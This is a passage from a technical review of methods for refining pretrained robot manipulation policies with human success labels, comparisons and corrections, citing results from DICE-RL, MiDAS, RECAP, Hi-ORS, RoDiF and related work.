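|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 98% |

The online workers who scored clips of a button-pressing arm gave the same good/bad label to a repeated clip 76% of the time. If their mistakes were random and independent, each label was correct about 86% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.55. This estimate is rough because repeated labels don't reveal mistakes that a person makes consistently.

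Collecting several scores before each update makes a low β safer. If a person scores the wrong movement five times, once with a mistaken +1 and four times with −1, the average is −0.6. With β at 0.25, the robot then makes that movement only 1% of the time. Averaging doesn't help if the person is wrong every time.

The penalty must also measure change from the original policy. If each update instead uses the latest policy as its prior, four updates with β = 1 and the same reward multiply the odds by e⁴, the same as one update with β = 0.25. The policy can then drift far from the original even though each update looks small.

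FDPP, which fine-tunes diffusion policies on human preferences, uses this kind of penalty. Other methods use a substitute, because it is hard to calculate how probable a particular movement is under a diffusion policy.

### Adding a correction to a frozen policy

A stricter protection is to leave the prior's weights unchanged. A fixed skill library does this too, but a *residual policy* can still alter the movement itself:

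a = a₀ + Δ(s, a₀)

Here a₀ is the frozen policy's action and Δ is a correction from a small new network. Switching off the correction restores the old behaviour exactly, including the policy's other skills. But while it is on, a badly trained Δ can still spoil a good movement, so the correction needs limits.

Sun and Song's method, DICE-RL (short for Distribution Contractive Reinforcement Learning), penalises large corrections. The residual network minimises

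−Q(s, a) + β × ‖Δ‖²

For normal distributions with the same fixed spread, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so this penalty closely resembles the one above. If the critic predicts a gain of 1 for every centimetre of correction, the best correction is 1/(2β) centimetres, which is half a centimetre when β is 1 and two centimetres when β is 0.25.

A penalty that always applies would also hold back useful corrections. DICE-RL therefore removes it when the critic scores the corrected action at least as high as the original and that score is slightly below the return the robot's stored attempts achieved from the same state. The second condition keeps the penalty in place when the critic's score is too optimistic.

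In simulation, software checked whether each attempt had succeeded. On a difficult tool-hanging task, DICE-RL started with a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. That policy succeeded 45% of the time, and DICE-RL raised its success rate above 90% after about 2,000 practice attempts. Two other residual methods, ResFit and EXPO, did well on easier tasks, but their performance collapsed on the longer ones. Sun and Song suggest that these methods lacked a strong enough pull towards the pretrained policy, though they also differ from DICE-RL in other ways.

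The prior's training also affected refinement. Policies from the middle of training on demonstrations were easier to refine than policies trained for longer, which proposed good actions less often. On one two-armed task, a prior trained on demonstrations from people of mixed skill performed better before refinement than one trained on skilled demonstrations, but worse after it. Its failures were more varied, so the residual network had more kinds of mistakes to correct.

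In the experiments on a real arm, a human operator watched every attempt, stopped it when it had clearly failed, and entered a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The tasks were inserting a gear, screwing in a light bulb and threading a rubber belt around two pulleys, and the starting policies had learned from 40, 100 and 265 demonstrations, respectively. The system updated the residual network after every ten attempts, and the refined policies worked reliably on all three tasks. This is direct evidence that simple success-or-failure labels from a person can refine a pretrained policy on a real robot. Sun and Song note that consistent labeling was important for stable learning, so the operator's mistakes could still do harm despite the penalty.

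The permitted size of a correction involves a similar trade-off to β. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, apply the correction inside the frozen policy, to a compressed summary of what the robot observes, instead of to its movements. They varied the scale of the correction on a simulated task in which the prior succeeded about 40% of the time:

| Scale of the correction | Final success |
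|---|---|
| 0.10 | 86% |
| 0.15 | 95% |
| 0.20 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 74% |

Small corrections made learning slow. With large ones, the untrained network could push the summary far from anything the frozen policy had been trained on. Performance at the largest scale still ended well above the starting level, so in this experiment large corrections limited the improvement without destroying the prior. The reward was an automatic success signal, free of the mistakes a person would make.

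### Choosing the noise

*Noise steering* can also change the behaviour of a diffusion or flow policy without updating its weights or editing its output. In most designs, the starting noise and the observation determine the action, so noise steering trains a small network to choose the noise. Its best-known version, DSRL, trains this network by reinforcement learning.

A very simple policy might start from one random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the number is below 1.28, which happens 90% of the time, the robot goes left. Otherwise it goes right. A network that always supplies 2 in place of the random number makes the robot go right every time. But if the policy goes left for every number, no choice of number will make the robot go right.

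Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, state the limit mathematically. Steering multiplies the probability of each sequence of actions by some finite weight:

new probability = old probability × weight

If a movement's old probability is zero, its new one is also zero. The exponential weights in the penalty formula have the same limitation. Praise can't help either, because the robot never makes the movement a person would praise. In a real network, few movements have a probability of exactly zero, but a movement can be so rare that the robot never makes it during practice.

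Noise steering can also have trouble producing movements that the policy can make, because a confident policy turns most noise into nearly the same action. In one version of π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, Gökmen and colleagues found that changing the noise by one unit moved the actions by only about a thousandth of a unit per dimension on average. They therefore add a small push at every denoising step. The late pushes have a large effect because the sample is by then close to the final action.

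This *flow steering* raised π0.5's success on a set of difficult simulated tasks from 5.3% to 20.6%, and its score on a real arm from 32% to 79%, without using a reward. A person can supply a target by clicking on an object or pressing direction keys, or a vision-language model can point to one. In the simulated comparisons, the simulator supplied the target positions. The results show that a frozen policy can have useful skills it seldom uses. However, a target specifies where the robot should go, which is information that scalar feedback lacks.

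Residual corrections and noise steering have different weaknesses. A small residual can adjust a grasp but can't easily turn a movement to the left into one to the right. Noise steering can switch between such movements but can't make an adjustment that the policy never makes. Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*, trained one network to choose both the noise and the correction for a simulated arm with a multi-fingered hand. The prior for each of six tasks had learned from about 400 demonstrations:

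| Training | Grasping | Stacking | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Noise steering (DSRL) | 73% | 14% | 48% |
| Residual only (ResiP) | 65% | 67% | 43% |
| Both (RFS) | 90% | 95% | 86% |

Noise steering helped little with stacking, which requires precise placement. Another residual method, Policy Decorator, averaged only 29%, so the residual's design also matters.

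The reward was automatic in simulation. In the real-robot experiments, software calculated it by tracking the objects, and people contributed 50 corrective demonstrations. When the robot picked up and placed objects it had not trained on, using both kinds of adjustment raised success from 40% to 70%. Noise steering alone raised it to 60%, and the residual alone lowered it to 36%. Because people gave corrections rather than scores, the results provide little evidence of how well RFS would work with human scores.

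### MiDAS: learning from one demonstration

Kowshik and colleagues compared several of these methods on π0.5, a pretrained policy that failed every attempt at ten long simulated tasks from the LIBERO-Long benchmark, such as putting two groceries in a basket. Training it on one demonstration per task raised average success to 33.5%, ranging from 4% to 84% across tasks. The policy usually went to the right object but often failed to grasp or align it.

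Their method, MiDAS, freezes the policy at this point and trains a second network that takes the policy's proposed action and puts out a revised one. Unlike a small additive correction, the revised action can be far from the proposal. Three measures guard against collapse:

- **Copying before correcting.** The new network first learns to reproduce the frozen policy's proposals, so that it doesn't start with random movements.
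- **Training the critic early.** The robot acts with the frozen policy for the equivalent of about 200 full-length attempts, and the critic learns from them before it influences any action.
- **Keeping successes in view.** A separate buffer stores successful attempts and supplies a fifth of every training batch.

If 4% of 200 attempts succeed, there are only eight successes to learn from. Without the separate buffer, they would make up a tiny part of each batch.

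The table gives average success over three runs. The second column covers three kitchen tasks from another simulated benchmark, RoboCasa:

| Training after one demonstration | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Noise steering (DSRL) | 33.5% | 19.1% |
| Copying the robot's own successes | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| DICE-RL | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| MiDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

Noise steering improved success on some tasks and reduced it on others, with no gain on average. On one task with two mugs, success fell from 30% to 17%. To find out why, Kowshik and colleagues examined one critical moment in a task. MiDAS succeeded with an action 4.5 units away from the nearest action sampled from the starting policy. The actions from noise steering stayed within about 0.02 units of the sampled actions and failed. This is only one moment, but it fits the argument that reweighting a policy's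 existing actions can't produce a movement the policy lacks.

DICE-RL's similar result on LIBERO-Long suggests that no single feature of MiDAS is responsible for the improvement. Both methods freeze the prior and learn corrections with a critic. DICE-RL fell behind mainly on a coffee-making task, where it averaged 19%. Kowshik and colleagues suspect this is because DICE-RL doesn't store new successes separately.

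Without the initial demonstration, MiDAS never succeeded, because the robot had no successes to learn from. Every method, including MiDAS, failed on a fourth kitchen task, loading a dishwasher. Learning collapsed when an image network trained from scratch replaced π0.5's pretrained visual features.

MiDAS did worse on a task with two coffee pots when it kept imitating successful attempts throughout training, although continued imitation had been the most useful part of the method in the simulated spacecraft experiment. The two results are compatible if staying close to old behaviour helps when that behaviour is nearly right and hinders the robot when it needs a new movement. However, each result comes from a single task.

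On a real two-armed robot, MiDAS raised success from 6 to 10 out of 15 attempts at sorting two blocks, and from 4 to 12 out of 15 at placing a knife and a toy doughnut on a plate. Each task took five to six hours of practice and 350 attempts. The only reward was whether the robot completed the task. In the simulated tests, the simulator determined this, so those results are only indirect evidence about human scores. Kowshik and colleagues don't state who or what determined it on the real robot. A person could mark 350 attempts, but with so few early successes, marking even one failure as a success could have a large effect.

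The refined policies kept much of what they had learned in pretraining. Rewording the instructions left success at 90%, and changing the objects' appearance lowered it from 89% to 82% on five tasks. But the policies handled new layouts badly. When the researchers swapped two objects, success was 0% both before and after refinement. When they moved objects by up to 10 centimetres, success was 36%, compared with 63% for a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations.

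These tests all used variations of the task the robot had practised, so they don't measure whether it forgot other tasks. It could have, because MiDAS trains π0.5 on the demonstration before freezing it. In simulation, this training changed the whole action network and image encoder. On the real robot, it updated small add-on matrices instead of the full action network. Most of the other priors described here could perform only one task, so they had no other skills to lose.

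### Letting the prior absorb corrections

A frozen prior stays safe but never improves, so the robot always depends on the extra network to repeat good corrections. In *Learning to Absorb Corrections*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) let the prior learn from these corrections. Their system, ACT-Flow, combines an imitation policy called ACT with a residual flow policy and trains ACT to copy the complete actions from successful attempts.

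Updating the prior makes the old corrections wrong. Suppose ACT, the prior, outputs a 2-millimetre movement, the residual adds 3 millimetres, and the resulting 5-millimetre movement succeeds. If ACT outputs 4 millimetres after training, adding the old correction would give 7. ACT-Flow therefore keeps the successful 5-millimetre movement as its target and recalculates the correction as 5 − 4 = 1 millimetre.

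The residual learns partly from such recalculated corrections and partly from the critic. For a given observation, the system generates eight candidate corrections and weights each one by

e^(Q/τ)

where τ plays the part of β. The candidates come from the latest version of the residual, so this weighting alone would allow the gradual drift described above. The successful actions act as an anchor. To keep ACT from forgetting its original training, half of its data continues to come from the demonstrations.

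Yuan and colleagues tested ACT-Flow on a real arm that inserted a power plug, a USB connector and a key, routed a cable through clips and threaded a needle. Over training, ACT's average success without the residual rose from 16% to 76%, so it had learned many of the corrections. With the residual, the system reached 88%.

A version with a frozen ACT still reached 84% success, so absorbing corrections made only a modest difference. The largest gain was on needle threading, where success rose from 60% to 68%. Learning from failures mattered more, as average success fell to 78% when the critic trained only on successful attempts.

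Two models supplied the reward. One estimated the robot's progress from each camera image, and the other, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, classified each attempt as a success or failure, matching human annotations 97% of the time. A person could mark success instead, but would find it much harder to replace the progress estimates, which arrived at every control step. A false success mark would also do more lasting harm than with a frozen prior, because ACT would learn to imitate the failed attempt and switching off the residual would no longer undo the mistake.

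## How are human judgements used to refine diffusion and vision-language-action policies?

COACH's update requires the probability of each movement, which is hard to compute for a large flow policy. Most researchers therefore use human judgements to decide which attempts the policy copies, to label the actions it trains on, or to train a separate reward model. The judgement usually covers a whole attempt or comes from a person taking over the controls, and rarely comes from a button pressed while the robot moves.

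### Hi-ORS: copy only the successes

A success mark can simply decide whether the robot should imitate an attempt. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, did this with π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence. Their method, Hi-ORS, discards failed attempts and continues ordinary flow training on the rest. The loss for one action is

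I × ‖v(s, x, u) − (a − z)‖², with x = (1 − u) × z + u × a

Here z is random starting noise, a is the recorded action, and x is the point a random fraction u of the way from z to a. The network's output v should match a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. I is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Copying only the successful attempts is like using CEILing's weighted loss with one label for the whole attempt. It has more effect here because a flow policy varies its behaviour. Suppose the policy approaches an object from the left and the right equally often, and succeeds in 30% of attempts from the left and 60% from the right. Two thirds of the successes come from the right, so a policy that copies them will approach from the right about 67% of the time. After another round, that rises to 80%.

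Hi-ORS has no critic whose early errors could mislead the policy, but its labels are crude. A fumbled grasp counts as good if the robot recovers, and a good approach is discarded if the robot later drops the object.

The researchers tested Hi-ORS on two real robots with three tasks: raising an arm to a target pose, packing detergent from a conveyor belt into a box, and inserting a thin moisturiser package into a base. They marked each attempt as a success or failure by hand. An operator could also take over during an attempt, and the system kept these corrections only if the attempt succeeded.

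After 1.5 hours of training on the insertion task, the policy succeeded 80% of the time. An attempt lasted about 20 seconds, so the person gave at most 270 marks during training. Across the three tasks, Hi-ORS beat behaviour cloning by 23.3 points on average. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning method that also accepts corrections, did as well at raising the arm, but its performance repeatedly dropped and it did poorly on the harder tasks. Q-chunking, which learns the value of whole action sequences, was steadier than HIL-SERL but did worse than Hi-ORS.

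These results depended on the corrections. When Lu and colleagues removed them, the success rate on the insertion task was 0%. They explain that without corrections, the policy could take an extremely long time to succeed, which left no successes to mark.

The researchers did not test the opposite case, in which the policy copies every attempt, including failures. The study therefore shows that success marks weren't enough on this task, but not how much the marks added to the corrections. Each success rate comes from only ten attempts. A different learning-rate schedule lowered the rate from 80% to 50%, and the researchers call this effect minor, so smaller differences deserve caution.

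### RECAP: tell the policy which actions were good

Discarding failed attempts removes data the robot could learn from. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) refines a later Physical Intelligence model with RECAP, a method that keeps every attempt and trains the policy with labels showing which actions were better than expected.

People supply the success labels. Amin and colleagues list this as a limitation of the system, along with the need for people to correct the robot and reset the scene. For the evaluation, raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined these judgements into one success label.

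RECAP turns the label into a reward for every step:

- **Last step of a success:** 0
- **Last step of a failure:** a large negative number
- **Every other step:** −1

A value network with its own pretrained vision-language model learns to predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action is then

(reward over the next N steps) + (value after N steps) − (value now)

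Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = +50, because the robot is now expected to finish 50 steps earlier than first predicted. If the network instead predicts 280 after a bad fold, the advantage is −30. One success mark can thus produce different labels for different parts of an attempt.

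During training, the policy receives "Advantage: positive" as an extra input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It learns to reproduce both kinds of action, each with its label. When the robot works on its own, the input is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

Bayes' rule shows how this changes the policy. Suppose the data contains 80% movements to the left and 20% to the right, and the advantage is positive for a quarter of the left movements and three quarters of the right ones. The probability of going right, given a positive label, is

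0.2 × 0.75 / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) ≈ 0.43

The policy now goes right about twice as often, but left is still more likely. A stronger version of the rule multiplies each action's original probability by the square of the factor by which it changed, which raises the probability of going right to 0.69. Neither version can add a movement that never appears in the data, and neither can the penalty formula. RECAP also labels every human correction as positive, which lets a person add new movements but assumes the corrections are good.

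In each round of training, the robot collects a batch of attempts, and the researchers then retrain both networks from their original pretrained versions, using all the data collected for the task so far. Restarting from those versions each time prevents gradual drift.

Two of the laundry experiments show the effect of success labels without corrections. In one, four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds. The success rate rose above 90% after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour ended about 50% higher than it started.

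The starting policy's success rate was already close to the maximum, so most of that gain came from speed. The labels alone can't explain this, because marking two folds as successful doesn't express a preference for the faster one. That preference comes from the penalty RECAP applies at every step.

In the other experiment, the robot had to meet a stricter standard by folding an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. It started from a position in which the original policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that people's success marks can remove a specific fault from a large pretrained policy. But it took 1,200 marks for one shirt in one starting position. Those attempts would have taken about 67 hours of robot time if each had lasted the full 200 seconds allowed.

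RECAP more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and more varied laundry. It used both success labels and corrections for these tasks and for assembling boxes, where each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Throughput on the boxes fell after the first round, then doubled by the end of the second.

Amin and colleagues also tried two other ways to learn from the T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies actions but gives more weight to those with higher advantage, produced a reasonably successful but much slower policy. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, needed very small updates to stay stable and performed poorly. All three methods used the same marks, so the results depend heavily on how a method uses them.

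RECAP worked without corrections but Hi-ORS did not, probably because RECAP's starting policies already succeeded often enough to provide useful examples. The two methods also differed in their tasks and learning rules. Since π0.7 no longer needs task-specific training for laundry or espresso, this kind of refinement may now matter most for unusual tasks or standards.

### Can a learned judge replace the person?

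Zang and colleagues used human judgements in two of their reinforcement learning tasks with the USER system: tightening a bottle cap and moving a toy duck between trays. For the cap, the operator pressed a foot pedal when the robot succeeded. The success rate on both tasks approached 100%, although moving the duck took longer to learn.

Both runs trained small image-based networks rather than refining a large pretrained policy. They used 20 demonstrations for the cap and 40 for the duck, which supplied half of each training batch.

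The USER runs that started from a large pretrained policy used π0, and operators gave corrections instead of rewards. After about 30 minutes of corrections, π0's success at moving objects rose from 39 to 58 out of 60 attempts. On a longer table-clearing task, it rose from 9 to 16 out of 20. USER therefore tested human marks and a large pretrained model separately. Hi-ORS and RECAP combine the two, but they use one mark per attempt rather than live scores for individual movements.

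Operators recorded 20 successful attempts to build USER's learned reward model, which matched human marks on peg insertion. They held the robot still for 20 time steps after each attempt so that about a quarter of the frames showed success.

In the Hi-ORS experiment, after the same 1.5 hours of training, the policy reached 60% with a learned judge instead of 80%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes wrongly detected success while a person was helping the robot recover from an error, and that Hi-ORS then copied those attempts as if they had succeeded.

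The policies differ by only two successes in ten test attempts each, but the explanation is plausible. The peg always went into a slot at a fixed position, so every success looked much the same. A judge trained on such pictures may fail when corrections lead the robot into situations that those pictures don't show. Marking each attempt by hand takes only a moment, so there may be little reason to replace the person unless the robot practises unattended.

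### Action Preference Optimization: a takeover as a bad mark

Xia and colleagues use Action Preference Optimization to learn from takeovers without asking for scores. The method labels the ten steps before a takeover as undesirable and all other steps, including the correction, as desirable.

The real robot recorded twenty actions a second, so ten steps cover half a second. This is within the usual human reaction delay, which makes those steps a reasonable guess at which actions caused the takeover. Some bad steps will still count as good if the operator reacts more slowly, starting with the earliest, and some good steps will count as bad if the operator sees the mistake coming.

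The method suits VLAs that choose each movement from a list of numbered options, called tokens, because the model calculates a probability for every token. Training compares the new probability of an action with its probability under the policy at the start of the round, π_ref:

g = log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))

It then maximises the average of

λ_D × S(g − k) for desirable actions

λ_U × S(k − g) for undesirable actions

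S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, k is the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the two λs are weights.

Because S levels off, the policy gains little from making an already unlikely bad action even less likely. With k at 0 and λ_U at 1, an undesirable action contributes 0.50 at its original probability, 0.91 at a tenth of it and 0.99 at a hundredth of it. This avoids the runaway effect of a negative weight in CEILing's loss.

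The weights depend on how far the policy's predicted movement is from the recorded one. Each action's error is divided by the total error in its training batch to give a share w, and then

λ_D = 1 − e^(−β_D × w)

λ_U = e^(−β_U × w)

Suppose both βs are 5. A desirable action gets a weight of 0.39 if its share is 0.1 and 0.92 if its share is 0.5, so training concentrates on good movements that the policy doesn't yet make. At the same shares, an undesirable action gets weights of 0.61 and 0.08, so training concentrates on mistakes that the policy is still close to making. The calculation uses physical distance because two tokens can have very different probabilities but represent almost the same movement.

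Xia and colleagues tested the method in simulation with OpenVLA, a pretrained VLA, after training it on 300 demonstrations per task. They then collected 50 attempts per task with a person ready to intervene. The table gives average success on four tasks:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| Copying all the data (DAgger) | 39.0% |
| Copying with extra weight on corrections (Sirius) | 39.5% |
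| Good/bad labels without the error-based weights (KTO) | 43.5% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% |

The error-based weights account for at most 4.5 points of the gain, nearly all of it from one coffee-making task. They made no difference on two of the four tasks. The remaining 3 points can't be credited to the bad labels alone, because KTO, unlike the two copying methods, also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point.

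That limit may explain why the method also preserved old skills. The researchers changed the position, background or texture of objects in three tasks and trained the policy on a mixture of 20 new attempts and 20 old demonstrations. Average success rose from 21.3% to 28.0% in the changed scenes and from 39.3% to 45.3% in the original scenes. Imitating all the data instead lowered success in the original scenes to 30.7%.

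The method also improved a second VLA, π0-FAST, from 68% to 76% on the coffee task and from 64% to 74% on a stacking task. People supplied the good/bad labels only by taking over from the robot, so these experiments did not test how well pressing "bad" would work without a correction.

### FDPP: turn comparisons into a reward

Each denoising step of a diffusion policy samples from a normal distribution, so the step's probability is easy to calculate even though the finished movement's probability isn't. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) treats each denoising step as an action and applies PPO to it, using a reward that comes from human comparisons.

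In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, a person compared pairs of moments from the pretrained policy's attempts and chose the better moment in each pair. The person wanted the robot's tip to stay out of one corner of the workspace. A reward model was trained on 1,024 pairs, using the same preference formula as Pref-GUIDE, to give each moment a single score. The reward for a planned movement was the total score over the next few moments.

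In two block-stacking experiments, the labels favoured either a smaller distance between the blocks' centres or a smaller angle between their sides. The table shows the final position and the success rate before and after refinement:

| Preference | Final distance or angle | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the corner | not reported | 98% → 90% |
| Centre the blocks | 3.91 cm → 0.94 cm | 88% → 92% |
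| Line up the sides | 33.0° → 21.2° | 88% → 96% |

Avoiding the corner also doubled the average length of an attempt, from 58 to 120 steps, because the robot had to go around. Chen and colleagues report that the share of attempts entering the forbidden corner changed from 0% to 100%, which would mean the refined policy always did what the person disliked. The percentages probably show the share that stayed out, since the researchers' pictures of the robot's paths reportedly show the intended change.

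The comparisons covered only the new preference, and the robot earned no reward for pushing the block to its target, so the penalty for leaving the original policy had to preserve that skill. When the penalty was too weak, success on the pushing task fell sharply, and when it was too strong, the robot's behaviour hardly changed.

### RoDiF: skip the reward model

The penalty formula, which turns rewards into new action probabilities, also works in reverse:

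r(a) = β × log(π(a) / π₀(a)) + a constant

A policy's change from the prior therefore implies a reward, so training can fit the policy directly to comparisons without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), developed for language models, works this way. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies it to diffusion policies by adding up the log ratios over all the denoising steps.

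The constant cancels when comparing two actions in the same state. But people would find it tedious to compare single actions, so RoDiF uses comparisons of whole attempts and assumes that each step of the better attempt is better than the matching step of the worse one. The assumption is rough because a good attempt can contain clumsy movements and the two attempts soon reach different states.

RoDiF's main addition is a defence against wrong labels. Let Δ be the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the preferred and the rejected action. Ordinary DPO minimises

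−log S(Δ)

A few wrong labels can strongly affect the policy. If a good policy has a Δ of −5 on a wrongly labelled comparison, that label adds about 5 to the loss, and at −10 it adds about 10. RoDiF instead counts S(Δ) as a vote between 0 and 1 and requires only that the total reach a chosen share of the maximum. With ten comparisons and an allowance of 30%, a policy needs about seven votes, and each wrong label can lower its total by at most one.

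The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks in which the robot could succeed in several ways and one way was preferred. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way, then how often it completed the task:

| Task | Preferred behaviour before | After, all labels correct | After, 30% wrong | Success before | Success after, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 20% | 88% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
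| Push blocks | 20% | 68% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Sort blocks | 23% | 38% | 33% | 82% | 84% |
| Align a box | 82% | 90% | 86% | 5% | 8% |
| Stack blocks | 26% | 52% | 41% | 23% | 27% |

With 30% of the labels wrong, RoDiF kept most of its gains on the first two tasks but changed the sorting policy only modestly. Alignment on the stacking task varied by about 11 points between results, so the gain there is less certain. The box policy rarely succeeded before or after refinement.

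The tests may also have been easier for RoDiF than learning from a real person would be. For avoiding obstacles and pushing blocks, the researchers set the allowance for wrong labels based on how many they had flipped, a number that someone teaching a real robot wouldn't know. For the other three tasks, they used a fixed allowance of 45%.

RoDiF's labelling procedure also helped its results. RoDiF sorted attempts into good and bad, paired every good attempt with every bad one, and flipped the preference in some pairs at random. With ten of each, there would be 100 pairs. If 30 were flipped, a typical good attempt would still be preferred in seven of its ten comparisons. But a person who mistook a bad attempt for a good one would get all ten of its comparisons wrong. RoDiF's results are evidence that it can handle random errors, but not that it can handle a consistent misunderstanding.

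### Would scores work as well as comparisons?

Good/bad scores would have given RoDiF the same information. Marking 20 attempts, ten as good and ten as bad, is enough to create all 100 pairs by matching each good attempt with each bad one, and it would take a person far less work than judging every pair.

Scores could also be more efficient than pairwise comparisons for a rule like FDPP's forbidden corner. Suppose the person cares only whether the tip is inside the corner, and it is inside in 20% of the moments. The two moments in a pair would then tie 68% of the time. FDPP's loss ignores ties, so only about 328 of the 1,024 pairs would help train the reward model. Scoring the same 2,048 moments separately would take twice as many judgements but give 2,048 usable labels.

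Comparisons have an advantage over numerical scores for qualities that vary by degree, such as how neatly two blocks line up, because a person can say which of two stacks is neater without deciding what score each deserves. But Hi-ORS and RECAP depend on whether an attempt succeeded, which comparisons alone can't establish.

Preferences and scores both reduce several wishes to one judgement. If one attempt is faster and the other is gentler, a person may not know which to prefer or score higher. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two attempts on each one separately. A reward model takes an attempt and the name of a quality as input, and scores the attempt on that quality. The policy then trains with all these scores as extra inputs, much as RECAP's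 policy trains with its advantage label.

Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 points better than methods that learned from success marks or overall comparisons. People can also change the balance of qualities in the finished policy's behaviour without retraining it. Torne and colleagues collected comparisons, but the same design could accept a separate rating for each quality. This would keep scoring fast and avoid much of the ambiguity of a single number, but it would require more ratings per attempt.

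### Success labels against corrections on the same robot

Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *PreferenceFlow*, provide a more direct comparison between outcome labels and corrections. They trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations for each of four precise tasks: inserting an Ethernet plug, a USB plug, a SATA connector and a charger. They then compared several ways of improving the resulting policies, with 50 test attempts per task:

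| Method | Additional information | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 69.0% |
| QGF | Success and failure labels | 76.0% |
| FlowDAgger | Corrections, used to choose the starting noise | 78.5% |
| Intervention BC | Corrections, copied by the policy | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | Corrections, used as comparisons | 90.5% |

QGF trains a critic on the labels, then nudges the frozen policy's action at each denoising step to raise the critic's score. PreferenceFlow nudges actions similarly but replaces the critic with a model of human preferences. Whenever a person took over, the researchers generated the movement the robot would have made from the same starting point and trained the model to rate the person's ten steps above the robot's.

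Since the two methods steer the policy in the same way and use similar networks, much of the 14.5-point difference probably comes from their training data. For the corrections, a person took control for two to five seconds in each of 50 attempts per task. On tasks where a plug may narrowly miss its socket, these corrections show which way to move, while a failure label doesn't.

The comparison still puts outcome labels at a disadvantage. QGF's critic learned from 50 failures by the robot and 50 successful human demonstrations, but no successes by the robot, so it could have partly learned to recognise human movements instead of good ones. PreferenceFlow also had two extra training terms that kept its adjustments small where they weren't needed. Labelling a mixture of the robot's own successes and failures, as in RECAP, might have narrowed the gap.
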